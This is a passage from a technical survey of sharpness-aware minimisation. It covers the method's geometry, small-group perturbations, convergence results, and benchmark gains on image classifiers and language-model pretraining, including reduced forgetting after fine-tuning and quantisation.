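At the point $(0.1, 1)$ the gradient is $(1, 1)$, so ordinary gradient descent changes both weights equally. With a learning rate of 0.05, it moves to $(0.05, 0.95)$. SAM with $\rho = 0.1$ first moves uphill by $0.1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.071$ in each coordinate, to $(0.171, 1.071)$, where the gradient is $(1.71, 1.07)$. It then uses that gradient to update the original point, with the same learning rate, and reaches about $(0.015, 0.946)$. Almost all of the extra movement is along the steep direction.

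The same happens in general. To first order,

$$\nabla L(w+\hat\delta) \approx g + \frac{\rho}{\|g\|}Hg,$$

so SAM multiplies the part of the gradient that lies along a direction of curvature $c$ by $1 + \rho c/\|g\|$. In the example this factor is 1.71 for the curvature of 10 and 1.07 for the curvature of 1. The right-hand side is also the gradient of $L + \rho\|\nabla L\|$, which means that SAM approximately penalises the length of the gradient.

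Sharpness-aware minimisation computes a gradient at the perturbed point and applies it at the original weights. Danskin's theorem would justify this step, as it does for adversarial training, if the uphill move reached the exact maximum in the ball. But a single uphill step usually ends somewhere else. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, therefore call it a common misinterpretation that applying this gradient necessarily reduces the worst nearby loss. They propose a geometric explanation, in which the gradient at the perturbed point gives a better direction from the original weights towards the worst nearby point than the local gradient does, so stepping the opposite way leads more directly away from the high loss.

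The two-weight example agrees. The exact worst point within the radius is about $(0.187, 1.049)$, and the loss there is 0.725, compared with 0.719 at the point SAM uses. The directions are:

| Gradient | Value | Angle from the steep axis |
|---|---|---|
| At the original weights | (1.00, 1.00) | 45° |
| At SAM's perturbed point | (1.71, 1.07) | 32° |
| The same, with the second-order term restored | (1.93, 1.05) | 28° |
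| At the exact worst point | (1.87, 1.05) | 29° |

The direction from the starting weights to the worst point is 29°, so SAM's gradient is off by 3° and the local gradient by 16°. Chen and Zhou prove that when a loss is quadratic and curves upward in every direction, it is higher along SAM's gradient than along the local gradient beyond some distance from $w$. At very short distances the loss is higher along the local gradient, which is by definition the direction of steepest ascent. They also plotted the loss around a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-100. SAM's gradient again pointed closer to the worst point than the local gradient did, but it was often only a rough guide, and its accuracy varied widely during training.

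### Perturbations from small groups of examples

The objective above takes the maximum over the whole training set, with one perturbation shared by all $n$ examples. Researchers call that version n-SAM. The pseudocode computes a separate perturbation for every batch instead, and large training runs divide the work further. When Foret and colleagues trained on eight processors, each one received an eighth of the batch, computed its own perturbation and its own perturbed gradient, and only then shared the result. With a batch $B$ split into groups $G_j$ of $m$ examples, the update is

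$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\frac{m}{|B|}\sum_j \nabla L_{G_j}\!\left(w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{G_j}(w)}{\|\nabla L_{G_j}(w)\|}\right).$$

This version, m-SAM, reduces m-sharpness. Foret and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a range of group sizes $m$, and smaller groups tended to give lower test error. Splitting the batch also reduces communication between processors, because they do not have to synchronise a perturbation before computing the second gradient. On a single processor, however, small groups have to run one after another, which is slow.

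Behdin and colleagues point out in *mSAM* (2023) that this makes the number of groups an artefact of the hardware: the same code trains differently on four processors than on eight. They tune the number of groups as a setting in its own right. (Confusingly, their $m$ counts the groups, not the examples in each.)

Whether SAM works depends on how the weight perturbation is chosen. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) compared four ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, all with batches of 128: with no perturbation, a random one, one computed from the full training set, and one computed from the current batch. Only the last substantially lowered the test error.

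They then tested two possible reasons why small groups help. The first was that a single uphill step comes closer to the true maximum when fewer examples are involved. It does come closer, and for groups of 1,024 examples, 100 steps found up to ten times as much sharpness as one step. But training with ten uphill steps instead of one did not lower the test error, so better maximisation cannot explain why small groups help. The second was batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals using averages over the examples processed together and is known to regularise more strongly with small groups. But networks with group normalisation, which does not depend on the other examples, still improved clearly when $m$ fell from 256 to 4.

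Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, offer an explanation based on the differences between examples. If two examples have equal and opposite gradients, their average gradient is zero and a shared perturbation has no direction to follow. Computed separately, each example gets a perturbation of full length. The calculation is simplest for SAM without normalisation, where the perturbation is $\rho\nabla L_G(w)$. A Taylor expansion gives

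$$\nabla L_G(w+\rho\nabla L_G(w)) \approx \nabla\!\left(L_G(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\nabla L_G(w)\|^2\right).$$

The squared length of a group's gradient is, on average, the squared length of the full gradient plus a contribution from noise. Averaged over random groups of size $m$, the method therefore follows the gradient of

$$L(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\nabla L(w)\|^2 + \frac{\rho}{2m}\,\mathrm{tr}\,V(w),$$

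where $V$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The last term penalises disagreement between examples, and it becomes eight times as strong when $m$ falls from 128 to 16. With a perturbation from the full training set it disappears, which would explain why n-SAM barely helps. Normalised SAM has no such tidy formula, but its penalty also grows as the groups shrink. Training with smaller batches would strengthen the penalty too, but it would make the updates noisier, whereas m-SAM averages over all groups before it moves the weights.

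Near a minimum, $V$ is close to the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, so the noise penalty roughly penalises the Hessian's trace. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues started from a published set of weights at a poor minimum, which SGD struggles to leave at the low learning rate they used. Smaller groups reduced the gradient noise more and led to a faster escape. This explains the stronger flattening well, but it explains the accuracy less well because flatness is an unreliable predictor of test error.

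Low m-sharpness does not guarantee low test error. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM with batches of 1,024 reached flatter minima, measured on groups of 128 examples, than ordinary training with batches of 128. Yet SAM's test error was higher on both CIFAR-10 (6.80%, compared with 6.17%) and CIFAR-100 (28.31%, compared with 25.06%).

### Closer approximations that do not help

In several experiments, solving SAM's worst-nearby-loss problem more accurately mostly failed to make SAM work better. This is evidence against the idea that SAM works because it minimises the worst nearby loss.

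The first candidate is the second-order term. Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without it. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction during the first half of training but diverged as the network neared convergence, and the network trained without the term had the lower test error. They could not explain this result, which comes from a single experiment on one small network. Including the term makes the gradient exact only for the loss at the end of one uphill step, and that loss only approximates the true maximum. Restoring the term therefore need not bring training closer to the stated objective, although it does in the two-weight example.

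Taking more uphill steps is a direct way to search for the maximum. Foret and colleagues tested this with 20 runs per setting. *1st-Order Magic* (Tiwary and Aananth, 2024) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the radius divided equally among the steps. Both studies used WideResNets, and the table gives their test errors.

| Uphill steps | CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Foret and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Tiwary and Aananth |
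|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77% | 16.72% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.76% | 16.59% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.73% | 16.62% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 2.77% | 16.60% | 2.6% |

On CIFAR-10 the extra steps made no difference. On CIFAR-100 they lowered the error by about 0.1 points, which is statistically significant but small given that they required up to three times as many gradient computations. For most of training, one step found nearly the same perturbation as several, so extra steps could add little. Towards the end of training on CIFAR-10, five steps found a maximum about 3% higher than one step did.

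Tiwary and Aananth's accuracies do not support the claim in their abstract that more precise approximations degrade generalisation. Sharpness, measured the same way for all networks, was 0.0048 after training with one uphill step and between 0.0081 and 0.0096 with more steps. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.003, so this is at most weak evidence that more precise approximations increase sharpness.

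Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that taking ten uphill steps merely moved the best radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.05. A more accurate search finds higher losses within the same radius, so the old radius becomes too large. Retuning the radius restores the accuracy but does not improve it. Chen and Zhou offer a geometric explanation. After several steps, the uphill path may have curved far from its initial direction. The gradient at its end can point towards high loss from there, yet point towards a flat region when applied at the original weights. They demonstrate this on an artificial function of two variables, which shows that it can happen but not how often it happens in a real network.

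The perturbation from the full training set is the clearest failure. It matches the stated objective more closely than a perturbation from a batch, but it takes far more computation and yields almost none of the benefit. This is also a problem for the PAC-Bayes argument. By Andriushchenko and Flammarion's reasoning, the bound is loosest for perturbations from small groups, even though using these is the only successful method.

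Studies differ on how much random perturbations help. Tiwary and Aananth replaced the gradient with a random vector of the same length and reached 96.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82.3% on CIFAR-100. They compared these results with the figures Foret and colleagues reported for SGD (96.5% and 81.2%) and SAM (97.3% and 83.5%). The random perturbation achieved about half of SAM's gain over SGD, although part of that may come from differences between the two sets of experiments. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who trained all their networks themselves, found only a marginal improvement.

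Tiwary and Aananth suspect that SAM benefits from always evaluating the loss at the edge of the ball, so that isolated spikes inside have no effect. But random perturbations of fixed length also lie on the edge, and they help less. The direction of the perturbation evidently matters, and so does the group of examples used to compute it. SAM's success is therefore weak evidence for the objective that inspired it. Researchers have since tried to explain that success by studying the update itself, including the kind of solution it favours among those that fit the training data equally well.

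### What normalising the gradient does

Dividing by $\|g\|$ gives every perturbation the same length $\rho$. Without the division, the perturbation $\rho g$ has length $\rho\|g\|$ and shrinks as the weights approach a minimum, so the method gradually turns into ordinary gradient descent.

*Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (Si and Yun, 2023) illustrates the difference with the function $(xy-1)^2$, which is twice the loss of the two-weight model in the rescaling objection. Its minima form a curve, and the flattest minimum with positive weights is at $(1,1)$. Gradient descent and unnormalised SAM stop wherever they reach the curve. Normalised SAM keeps moving along the curve towards $(1,1)$, because its perturbation does not shrink to zero with the loss.

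Normalisation made little difference to accuracy in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments. After 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, test error was 3.94% with normalisation and 4.15% without, compared with 4.75% for ordinary training, and the margins of error of the two SAM results overlap. On CIFAR-100 the errors were nearly equal, at 19.22% with normalisation and 19.30% without. The best radius $\rho$ was 0.2 with normalisation and 0.3 without, so anyone who removes normalisation has to tune the radius again.

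### Whether SAM converges

Gradient descent with a suitable step size approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Whether SAM does too depends on what happens to the perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that unnormalised SAM with noisy gradients converges at the same rate as SGD, provided that both the learning rate and the radius are smaller for longer runs, though the radius may shrink more slowly. In practice, however, people normalise the gradient and keep the radius $\rho$ fixed.

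Si and Yun analysed this practical version. Let $\beta$ be an upper limit on the curvature of the loss. For general smooth losses and exact gradients, they proved that after $T$ steps the average squared length of the gradient is at most a term that shrinks like $1/T$ plus a constant:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2 \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\right) + \beta^2\rho^2.$$

A better proof could not remove the constant's dependence on $\rho^2$, because SAM stops moving when the gradient at the perturbed point is zero, even if the original weights are not at a minimum. Si and Yun construct a sine wave with a period of $1.2\rho$, so each perturbation crosses most of a wave and SAM uses the slope of the next one. From a random starting point, SAM settles on a slope of this function with probability 1.

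Noisy gradients weaken SAM's convergence guarantees. With exact gradients and a loss that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, SAM reaches the minimum if the learning rate is small enough for the length of the run. With gradients from random examples, it may remain at a distance proportional to $\rho$ from the minimum, even on such a loss. For losses that are convex but may be flat in places, Si and Yun construct cases in which the excess loss is arbitrarily large, whatever the radius.

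These are one-dimensional worst cases, constructed to make the method get stuck. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not see problems this severe in real networks. After 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 trained with SAM classified every training image correctly, and its training loss was 0.0034, compared with 0.0013 for ordinary training. Fitting the training data completely can also do harm. When they replaced 60% of the training labels with random ones, SAM generalised better than ordinary training, but late in training it too began to fit the wrong labels and its test error rose.

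Adly and Le (2026), in *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examined what lies between the normalised and unnormalised versions. They divide the gradient by a power of its length:

$$\hat\delta = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|^{q}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1.$$

The perturbation then has length $\rho\|g\|^{1-q}$, so $q = 1$ is ordinary SAM and $q = 0$ is the unnormalised version. For $q$ above zero, they guarantee progress only until the gradient's length falls to about $(\beta\rho)^{1/q}$. This floor is exact on the parabola $L(w) = \tfrac12 w^2$ with $\rho = 0.1$, a learning rate of 1 and a start at $w = 2$. Ordinary SAM computes the gradient at 2.1 and moves to $-0.1$, then computes the gradient at $-0.2$ and moves to $0.1$, and it alternates between these two points forever. Gradient descent would reach the minimum in one step. With $q = \tfrac12$ the floor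 falls to 0.01, and with $q = 0$ the gradient goes to zero as long as $\beta\rho$ is below 1. Si and Yun's guarantee for such losses still holds, because it relies on a smaller learning rate for longer runs.

As a remedy, Adly and Le propose capping the perturbation at a fixed fraction of $\|g\|/\beta$. The cap has no effect far from a stationary point, but close to one it shrinks the perturbation in proportion to the gradient, and they prove that the gradient then goes to zero. They tested this with $q = \tfrac12$ on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley. The capped method reached a gradient length of $10^{-8}$ after 174,433 gradient computations, about twice as many as gradient descent needed. With ordinary SAM, the gradient length was still 0.003 after 800,001 computations.

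The cap requires an estimate of $\beta$, which is rarely available for a large network, and Adly and Le tested it only on functions of up to five variables with exact gradients. They do not claim that it leads to flatter minima. It may well lead to sharper ones, since in Si and Yun's example SAM moved along the valley to its flattest point because the perturbation did not vanish.

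## Gains on clean data, from image classifiers to language models

SAM lowers test error in most image experiments, by from a fraction of a percentage point to more than ten points. In language-model pretraining, plain SAM has tended to leave the loss unchanged or make it slightly worse, but the resulting models lose less of their ability during later fine-tuning or compression.

### Convolutional networks trained from scratch

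Foret and colleagues replaced the optimiser in existing training recipes with SAM and measured the change in test error. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they ran every setting five times from different random starting weights and chose the radius ρ using a held-out tenth of the training images. They allowed SGD twice as many epochs to equalise computation.

The table shows average test errors. PyramidNet is a deep convolutional network whose layers widen gradually. ShakeDrop is a regulariser that randomly distorts the outputs of layers during training, and AutoAugment is an automatically chosen set of image changes. Basic augmentation is flips and small shifts.

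| Network | Augmentation | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 200 epochs | Basic | 3.5% | 2.7% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 200 epochs | AutoAugment | 2.3% | 2.1% | 15.8% | 13.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1,800 epochs | Basic | 3.5% | 2.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1,800 epochs | AutoAugment | 2.2% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
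| PyramidNet | Basic | 4.0% | 2.7% | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | Basic | 2.5% | 2.1% | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | AutoAugment | 1.6% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 10.3% |

In the first row, SAM removes almost a quarter of the errors on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the differences are well above the margins of error, most of which are 0.1 or 0.2 points.

SAM helps less when training already uses other regularisers. On CIFAR-100, it lowers PyramidNet's error by 5.1 points with basic augmentation, by 1.2 points once ShakeDrop is added, and by only 0.3 points with both ShakeDrop and AutoAugment. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, however, the gain is over two points with either kind of augmentation. Longer training widens SAM's advantage over SGD, because SAM keeps improving after SGD has stopped. With basic augmentation on CIFAR-10, going from 200 to 1,800 epochs did not improve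 SGD's accuracy but lowered SAM's error from 2.7% to 2.4%.

On ImageNet, the published comparison matches epochs instead of computation, so SAM has about twice the budget in each pair of columns:

| Network | SAM, 100 epochs | Standard, 100 | SAM, 200 | Standard, 200 | SAM, 400 | Standard, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 22.9% | 21.4% | 22.3% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2% | 21.2% | 19.4% | 20.9% | 19.0% | 22.3% |
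| ResNet-152 | 19.2% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 20.3% | 18.4% | 20.9% |

At equal computation, with SAM run for 100 epochs and standard training for 200, SAM's advantage disappears for ResNet-50 (22.5% error with SAM, 22.3% without), but ResNet-152 still gains 1.1 points. When SAM runs for 200 epochs, its error on all three networks is 0.9 to 1.8 points below the lowest that standard training reached at any length. The two deeper networks overfitted between 200 and 400 epochs of standard training, so more computation would not have helped it.

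SAM improves accuracy less when it is used to fine-tune a strong pre-trained network. Foret and colleagues fine-tuned EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet and additional images, on nine datasets. SAM lowered the error on all nine, but by less than one percentage point each time. The error fell from 11.8% to 11.39% on ImageNet and from 4.07% to 3.92% on CIFAR-100.

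### Training with wrong labels

The largest differences appeared when Foret and colleagues gave random labels to part of the CIFAR-10 training set and left the test labels correct. They trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs. The table gives test accuracy. MentorMix is designed for training on wrong labels, and its figures come from earlier work. "Retrained" means a second network learned from the labels the first one predicted.

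| Wrong labels | SGD | Mixup | SAM | SAM, retrained | MentorMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 70.2% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 81.0% |

When 60% of the labels were wrong, SAM almost doubled the accuracy of SGD. Plain SGD is a weak baseline here, because a network that trains long enough memorises the wrong labels. Mixup is a fairer comparison, and SAM still beat it by 2 to 8 points. Plain SAM also came close to MentorMix, a considerably more complex method. Lower sharpness may not be the reason SAM resists wrong labels so well.

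### Vision transformers

A convolutional network processes neighbouring pixels together and applies the same filters everywhere. Vision transformers have to learn more of this structure from data, and in 2021 they usually needed very large datasets or strong augmentation to compete. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, suspected that sharp minima were part of the problem. After ordinary training on ImageNet, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 180 for a ResNet-152, 739 for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, and 1,644 for Mixer-B/16, which replaces attention with fully connected layers.

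Chen and colleagues then trained the same networks with SAM and left the other settings unchanged. They also tried strong augmentation, which combined mixup with random image changes. These are the accuracies on ImageNet:

| Network | Ordinary training | SAM | Strong augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.5% | 79.3% | 78.8% | 78.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% | 79.9% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
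| Mixer-B/16 | 66.4% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 78.1% |

SAM raised accuracy by 0.8 points for the ResNet, 5.3 for the transformer and 11.0 for the Mixer, so the networks with the fewest built-in assumptions about images gained most. A hybrid whose transformer receives features from a small ResNet gained 2.7 points. SAM's benefit partly overlaps with that of augmentation, since on top of strong augmentation it added 1.9 points for the transformer and almost nothing for the ResNet. For the same number of epochs, SAM used about twice the computation.

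The gains were even larger on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects to the test photographs, the transformer's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.5%. The choice of base optimiser also mattered less with SAM. Transformers usually train poorly with SGD, and ViT-B/16 reached only 71.5% with SGD, compared with 74.6% with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight. SAM raised these figures to 79.1% and 79.9%.

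Strong augmentation and SAM gave the transformer almost the same accuracy but had opposite effects on the steepest curvature of its loss, measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Augmentation raised this eigenvalue from 739 to 1,659, while SAM lowered it to 21. Both reduced the average loss under random weight noise, from 6.66 after ordinary training to 1.23 with augmentation and 0.96 with SAM. The largest eigenvalue is therefore a poor guide to accuracy here, as it was in the wider comparisons of sharpness measures.

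SAM improved accuracy much less when there was more training data. With a quarter of the ImageNet training images, it raised the transformer's accuracy by 14.4 points, from 52.4% to 66.8%, and the Mixer's by 25.6 points. When Chen and colleagues pre-trained with SAM on a larger version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned without it, the gains were 1.4 points for the transformer, 2.3 for the Mixer and 0.3 for the ResNet. They list this decline as a limitation of the method, and it matters for language models, which train on far more data.

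*Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for a smaller vision transformer. SAM raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.4% to 75.4% for ViT-S/16, but only from 77.0% to 77.3% for a ResNet-50.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its predictions match its accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. Of 100 predictions given 80% probability, for example, about 80 should be correct. Neural networks are often overconfident. Tan and colleagues measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group the test images by the probability of the predicted class, take the difference between average probability and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight.

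On ImageNet, SAM cut this error from 3.4% to 1.5% for the ResNet-50 and from 9.7% to 1.8% for ViT-S/16. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant fitted on held-out images, corrects overconfidence with far less computation. It reduced the error of the ordinarily trained networks to 1.8% and 3.7%, which is slightly worse than SAM alone for the ResNet-50 and clearly worse for ViT-S/16. For another transformer, ViT-S/32, ordinary training with temperature scaling did better than SAM alone (2.6% versus 3.0%). Adding temperature scaling to SAM reduced that network's error to 1.2%, so the two methods work well together.

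Tan and colleagues attribute the improvement to an implicit penalty on overconfident predictions. Moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss lowers the probability of the correct class, and they argue that minimising the loss at the shifted weights favours less extreme probabilities. They also propose CSAM, a variant that puts less emphasis on examples on which the network is already confident. CSAM lowered the calibration error a little further, to 1.2% for the ResNet-50 and 1.6% for ViT-S/16, without reducing accuracy.

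### Language-model pretraining

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its first and longest training phase, pretraining, uses a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a narrower task with much less data. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay applied SAM to fine-tuning in 2021 and reported better generalisation, but its use in pretraining remained largely unexplored. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found that SAM did slightly worse in pretraining than AdamW, the usual optimiser, despite using twice the computation per step.

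Their explanation starts from $H\hat\delta$, the term that SAM adds to the ordinary gradient to first order. For a network with one score $f_k$ per possible token, this extra term has two parts. Let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities, $y_k$ equal 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. For one prediction,

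$$H\hat\delta = \underbrace{J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J\,\hat\delta}_{\text{logit part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_w^2 f_k\,\hat\delta}_{\text{functional part}}.$$

The logit part depends on how the loss responds to the scores (logits), and the functional part depends on how the scores curve as the weights change.

A network can shrink the logit part without learning anything useful. With two possible tokens, every entry of the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ has size $p_1(1-p_1)$. That is 0.25 when the network gives both tokens equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one of them 99%, whether or not that token is correct. Overconfidence alone can make the loss look flat, which Singh and colleagues call spurious sharpness minimisation. Shrinking the functional part requires either better predictions or scores that depend more smoothly on the weights.

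They measured the logit and functional parts of SAM's extra term while training transformers with AdamW. For vision transformers on ImageNet, the two parts were similar in size through most of training. For language models on C4, a large collection of web text, the logit part dominated after the first few steps. The two parts also tended to point in opposing directions, so following SAM's extra term in a language model could make the functional part worse.

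This account appears to conflict with the calibration results, where SAM made image classifiers less confident. The conflict may arise because the balance of the two parts differs between images and text. Measuring the calibration of language models trained with SAM would directly test whether they become overconfident.

Singh and colleagues change one thing in the update. An ordinary gradient is the product $J^\top(p-y)$. SAM evaluates both factors at the perturbed weights, whereas their Functional-SAM evaluates only the first one there:

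$$\text{SAM: } J(w+\hat\delta)^\top\big(p(w+\hat\delta)-y\big), \qquad \text{Functional-SAM: } J(w+\hat\delta)^\top\big(p(w)-y\big).$$

This removes the logit part to first order and takes no more computation than SAM. For example, in a linear model $J$ does not depend on the weights, so Functional-SAM reduces to ordinary gradient descent, while SAM still changes the update through the probabilities.

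A second modification, preconditioning, adjusts SAM's perturbation for the large differences in gradient size between a transformer's layers. AdamW already makes this adjustment to weight updates, dividing each by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. Preconditioned SAM rescales the perturbation with the same estimates, which also weakens it in the directions that contribute most to the logit part. In a test with a network of two million parameters, the loss on held-out text was 3.90 with AdamW, 3.91 with SAM, 3.89 with preconditioning, 3.88 with Functional-SAM and 3.86 with both modifications combined.

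Singh and colleagues then trained larger networks in two ways. In one, every network trained for 10,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens. In the other, each network trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. In the table, "Modified" means Functional-SAM with preconditioning, and the parameter counts exclude the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens).

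| Parameters | AdamW, 10,000 steps | SAM, 10,000 steps | Modified, 10,000 steps | AdamW, 20 tokens per parameter | SAM, 20 tokens per parameter | Modified, 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | 3.57 | 3.59 | 3.53 | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.63 |
| 42.5 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.41 | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million | 3.28 | 3.29 | 3.25 | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 3.08 | failed | 3.05 | 2.63 | failed | 2.61 |

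The modified method had the lowest loss at every size, and its gains were far larger than the differences between random seeds. Plain SAM was consistently a little worse than AdamW. It broke down numerically at 1.2 billion parameters, but increasing the radius gradually at the start of the 10,000-step run fixed this and gave a loss of 3.08, the same as AdamW's. The best radius for SAM was the smallest one tried, and results worsened quickly as the radius increased.

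These comparisons use the same number of steps for both methods, so the modified method used about twice as much computation as AdamW. The table gives a rough idea of what AdamW could do with the extra computation. For the network with 117.9 million parameters, training on 20 tokens per parameter, or at least 2.4 billion tokens, used around twice as many tokens as the shorter run and lowered AdamW's loss by 0.16, while the modified method lowered the loss by only 0.02 to 0.03. Training longer with AdamW is therefore probably the better use of computation as long as unused text is available. Singh and colleagues expect the modified method to bring larger gains on noisier text and on text repeated during training. C4 is fairly clean, and they never trained their models on the same batch twice.

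Lower curvature again did not mean lower test loss. For the smallest network in the table, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, SAM reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 10.6 to 2.7, while the modified method reduced it only to 6.2. But SAM had the highest loss of all the methods, and the modified method had the lowest. The Hessian trace was a better guide to loss, at 4,898 for AdamW, 3,325 for SAM and 2,687 for the modified method.

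### Forgetting after fine-tuning and quantisation

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model, which can erase some of what it learned, and often quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits. Both move the weights away from where pretraining left them. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a flatter starting point makes this less harmful. Near a minimum, a change $\Delta$ to the weights raises the pretraining loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of that loss, so less curvature along $\Delta$ means less forgetting. This is a more direct reason to want flatness than its disputed link to test error.

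In their controlled experiments, Watts and colleagues pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on web text, with AdamW or with plain SAM. They tuned the learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM. They then fine-tuned each model on five datasets covering code, mathematics, instructions and music, always with AdamW and at many learning rates. At a high rate, a model learns the new task better but forgets more, so they compared models at the same loss on the new task and measured how much the pretraining loss had risen.

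Models pretrained with SAM had a similar or higher pretraining loss than those pretrained with AdamW, but they forgot less on all five datasets. In the clearest case, a 60-million-parameter model was pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code, which raised its pretraining loss by about 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW. SAM helped least on instruction data, possibly because that data is the most similar to the pretraining text. Its advantage grew with longer pretraining, since AdamW's models became more fragile as they trained on more tokens.

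Watts and colleagues found that models pretrained with SAM forgot less even when they compared models with equal pretraining loss. This suggests that SAM doesn't help merely by slowing learning, which would have an effect like stopping training early. They also found lower curvature along the actual fine-tuning updates after SAM. After pretraining on 24 billion tokens, rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.08 for SAM and 0.14 for AdamW. With the largest token budgets, AdamW's increase was two to three times SAM's.

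SAM and AdamW trained on equal numbers of tokens, so SAM again used about twice the computation. More tokens might not have helped AdamW, because longer training made its models more fragile. But a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final phase in which the learning rate falls also reduced AdamW's forgetting. Neither change needs extra computation, so both are worth trying before SAM for this purpose. The settings that minimised forgetting differed from those that gave the lowest pretraining loss. For one model, letting the learning rate fall over the last 20% of training gave the lowest loss, while 5%, the shortest period tried, gave the least forgetting.

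Using SAM only in that final phase kept much of its benefit and added about 10% to the computation. Watts and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 50 billion more, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Before any fine-tuning, the SAM model was slightly worse, averaging 42.9 on ten benchmarks compared with 43.2. But its average fell less than the AdamW model's after fine-tuning on three datasets: 31% less on MetaMath (mathematics problems), 22% less on StackMathQA (questions and answers about mathematics) and 35% less on Tülu-3 (instructions). SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on MusicPile, a music dataset.

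With 4-bit quantisation, the benchmark average fell to 38.9 for the AdamW model and 40.6 for the SAM model. Measured from AdamW's original score, SAM's drop was 40% smaller. Most of that difference comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where AdamW's score fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and SAM's from 42.5 to 35.2. Across the other nine benchmarks, SAM's drop was only about 17% smaller. Watts and colleagues list one random seed for these runs, so the size of the benefit at this scale is uncertain.

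## Changes to the perturbation and to its cost

Many variants of SAM aim for higher accuracy by changing how far and in which direction the weights move before SAM computes the second gradient, or how it uses that gradient. Others try to keep SAM's accuracy with less computation than two backpropagations per step.

### The shape of the neighbourhood

SAM limits the total length of the perturbation, whatever the size of the weights it moves, so the rescaling objection applies to its update too. Adaptive SAM (ASAM), which Kwon and colleagues proposed together with adaptive sharpness, limits the relative change $u = \delta/|w|$ to length $\rho$ instead. To first order, the rise in loss is $u^\top(|w|\odot g)$, where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. It is largest when $u$ points along $|w|\odot g$, and converting back to $\delta$ gives

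$$\hat\delta = \rho\,\frac{|w|^2\odot g}{\big\||w|\odot g\big\|_2}.$$

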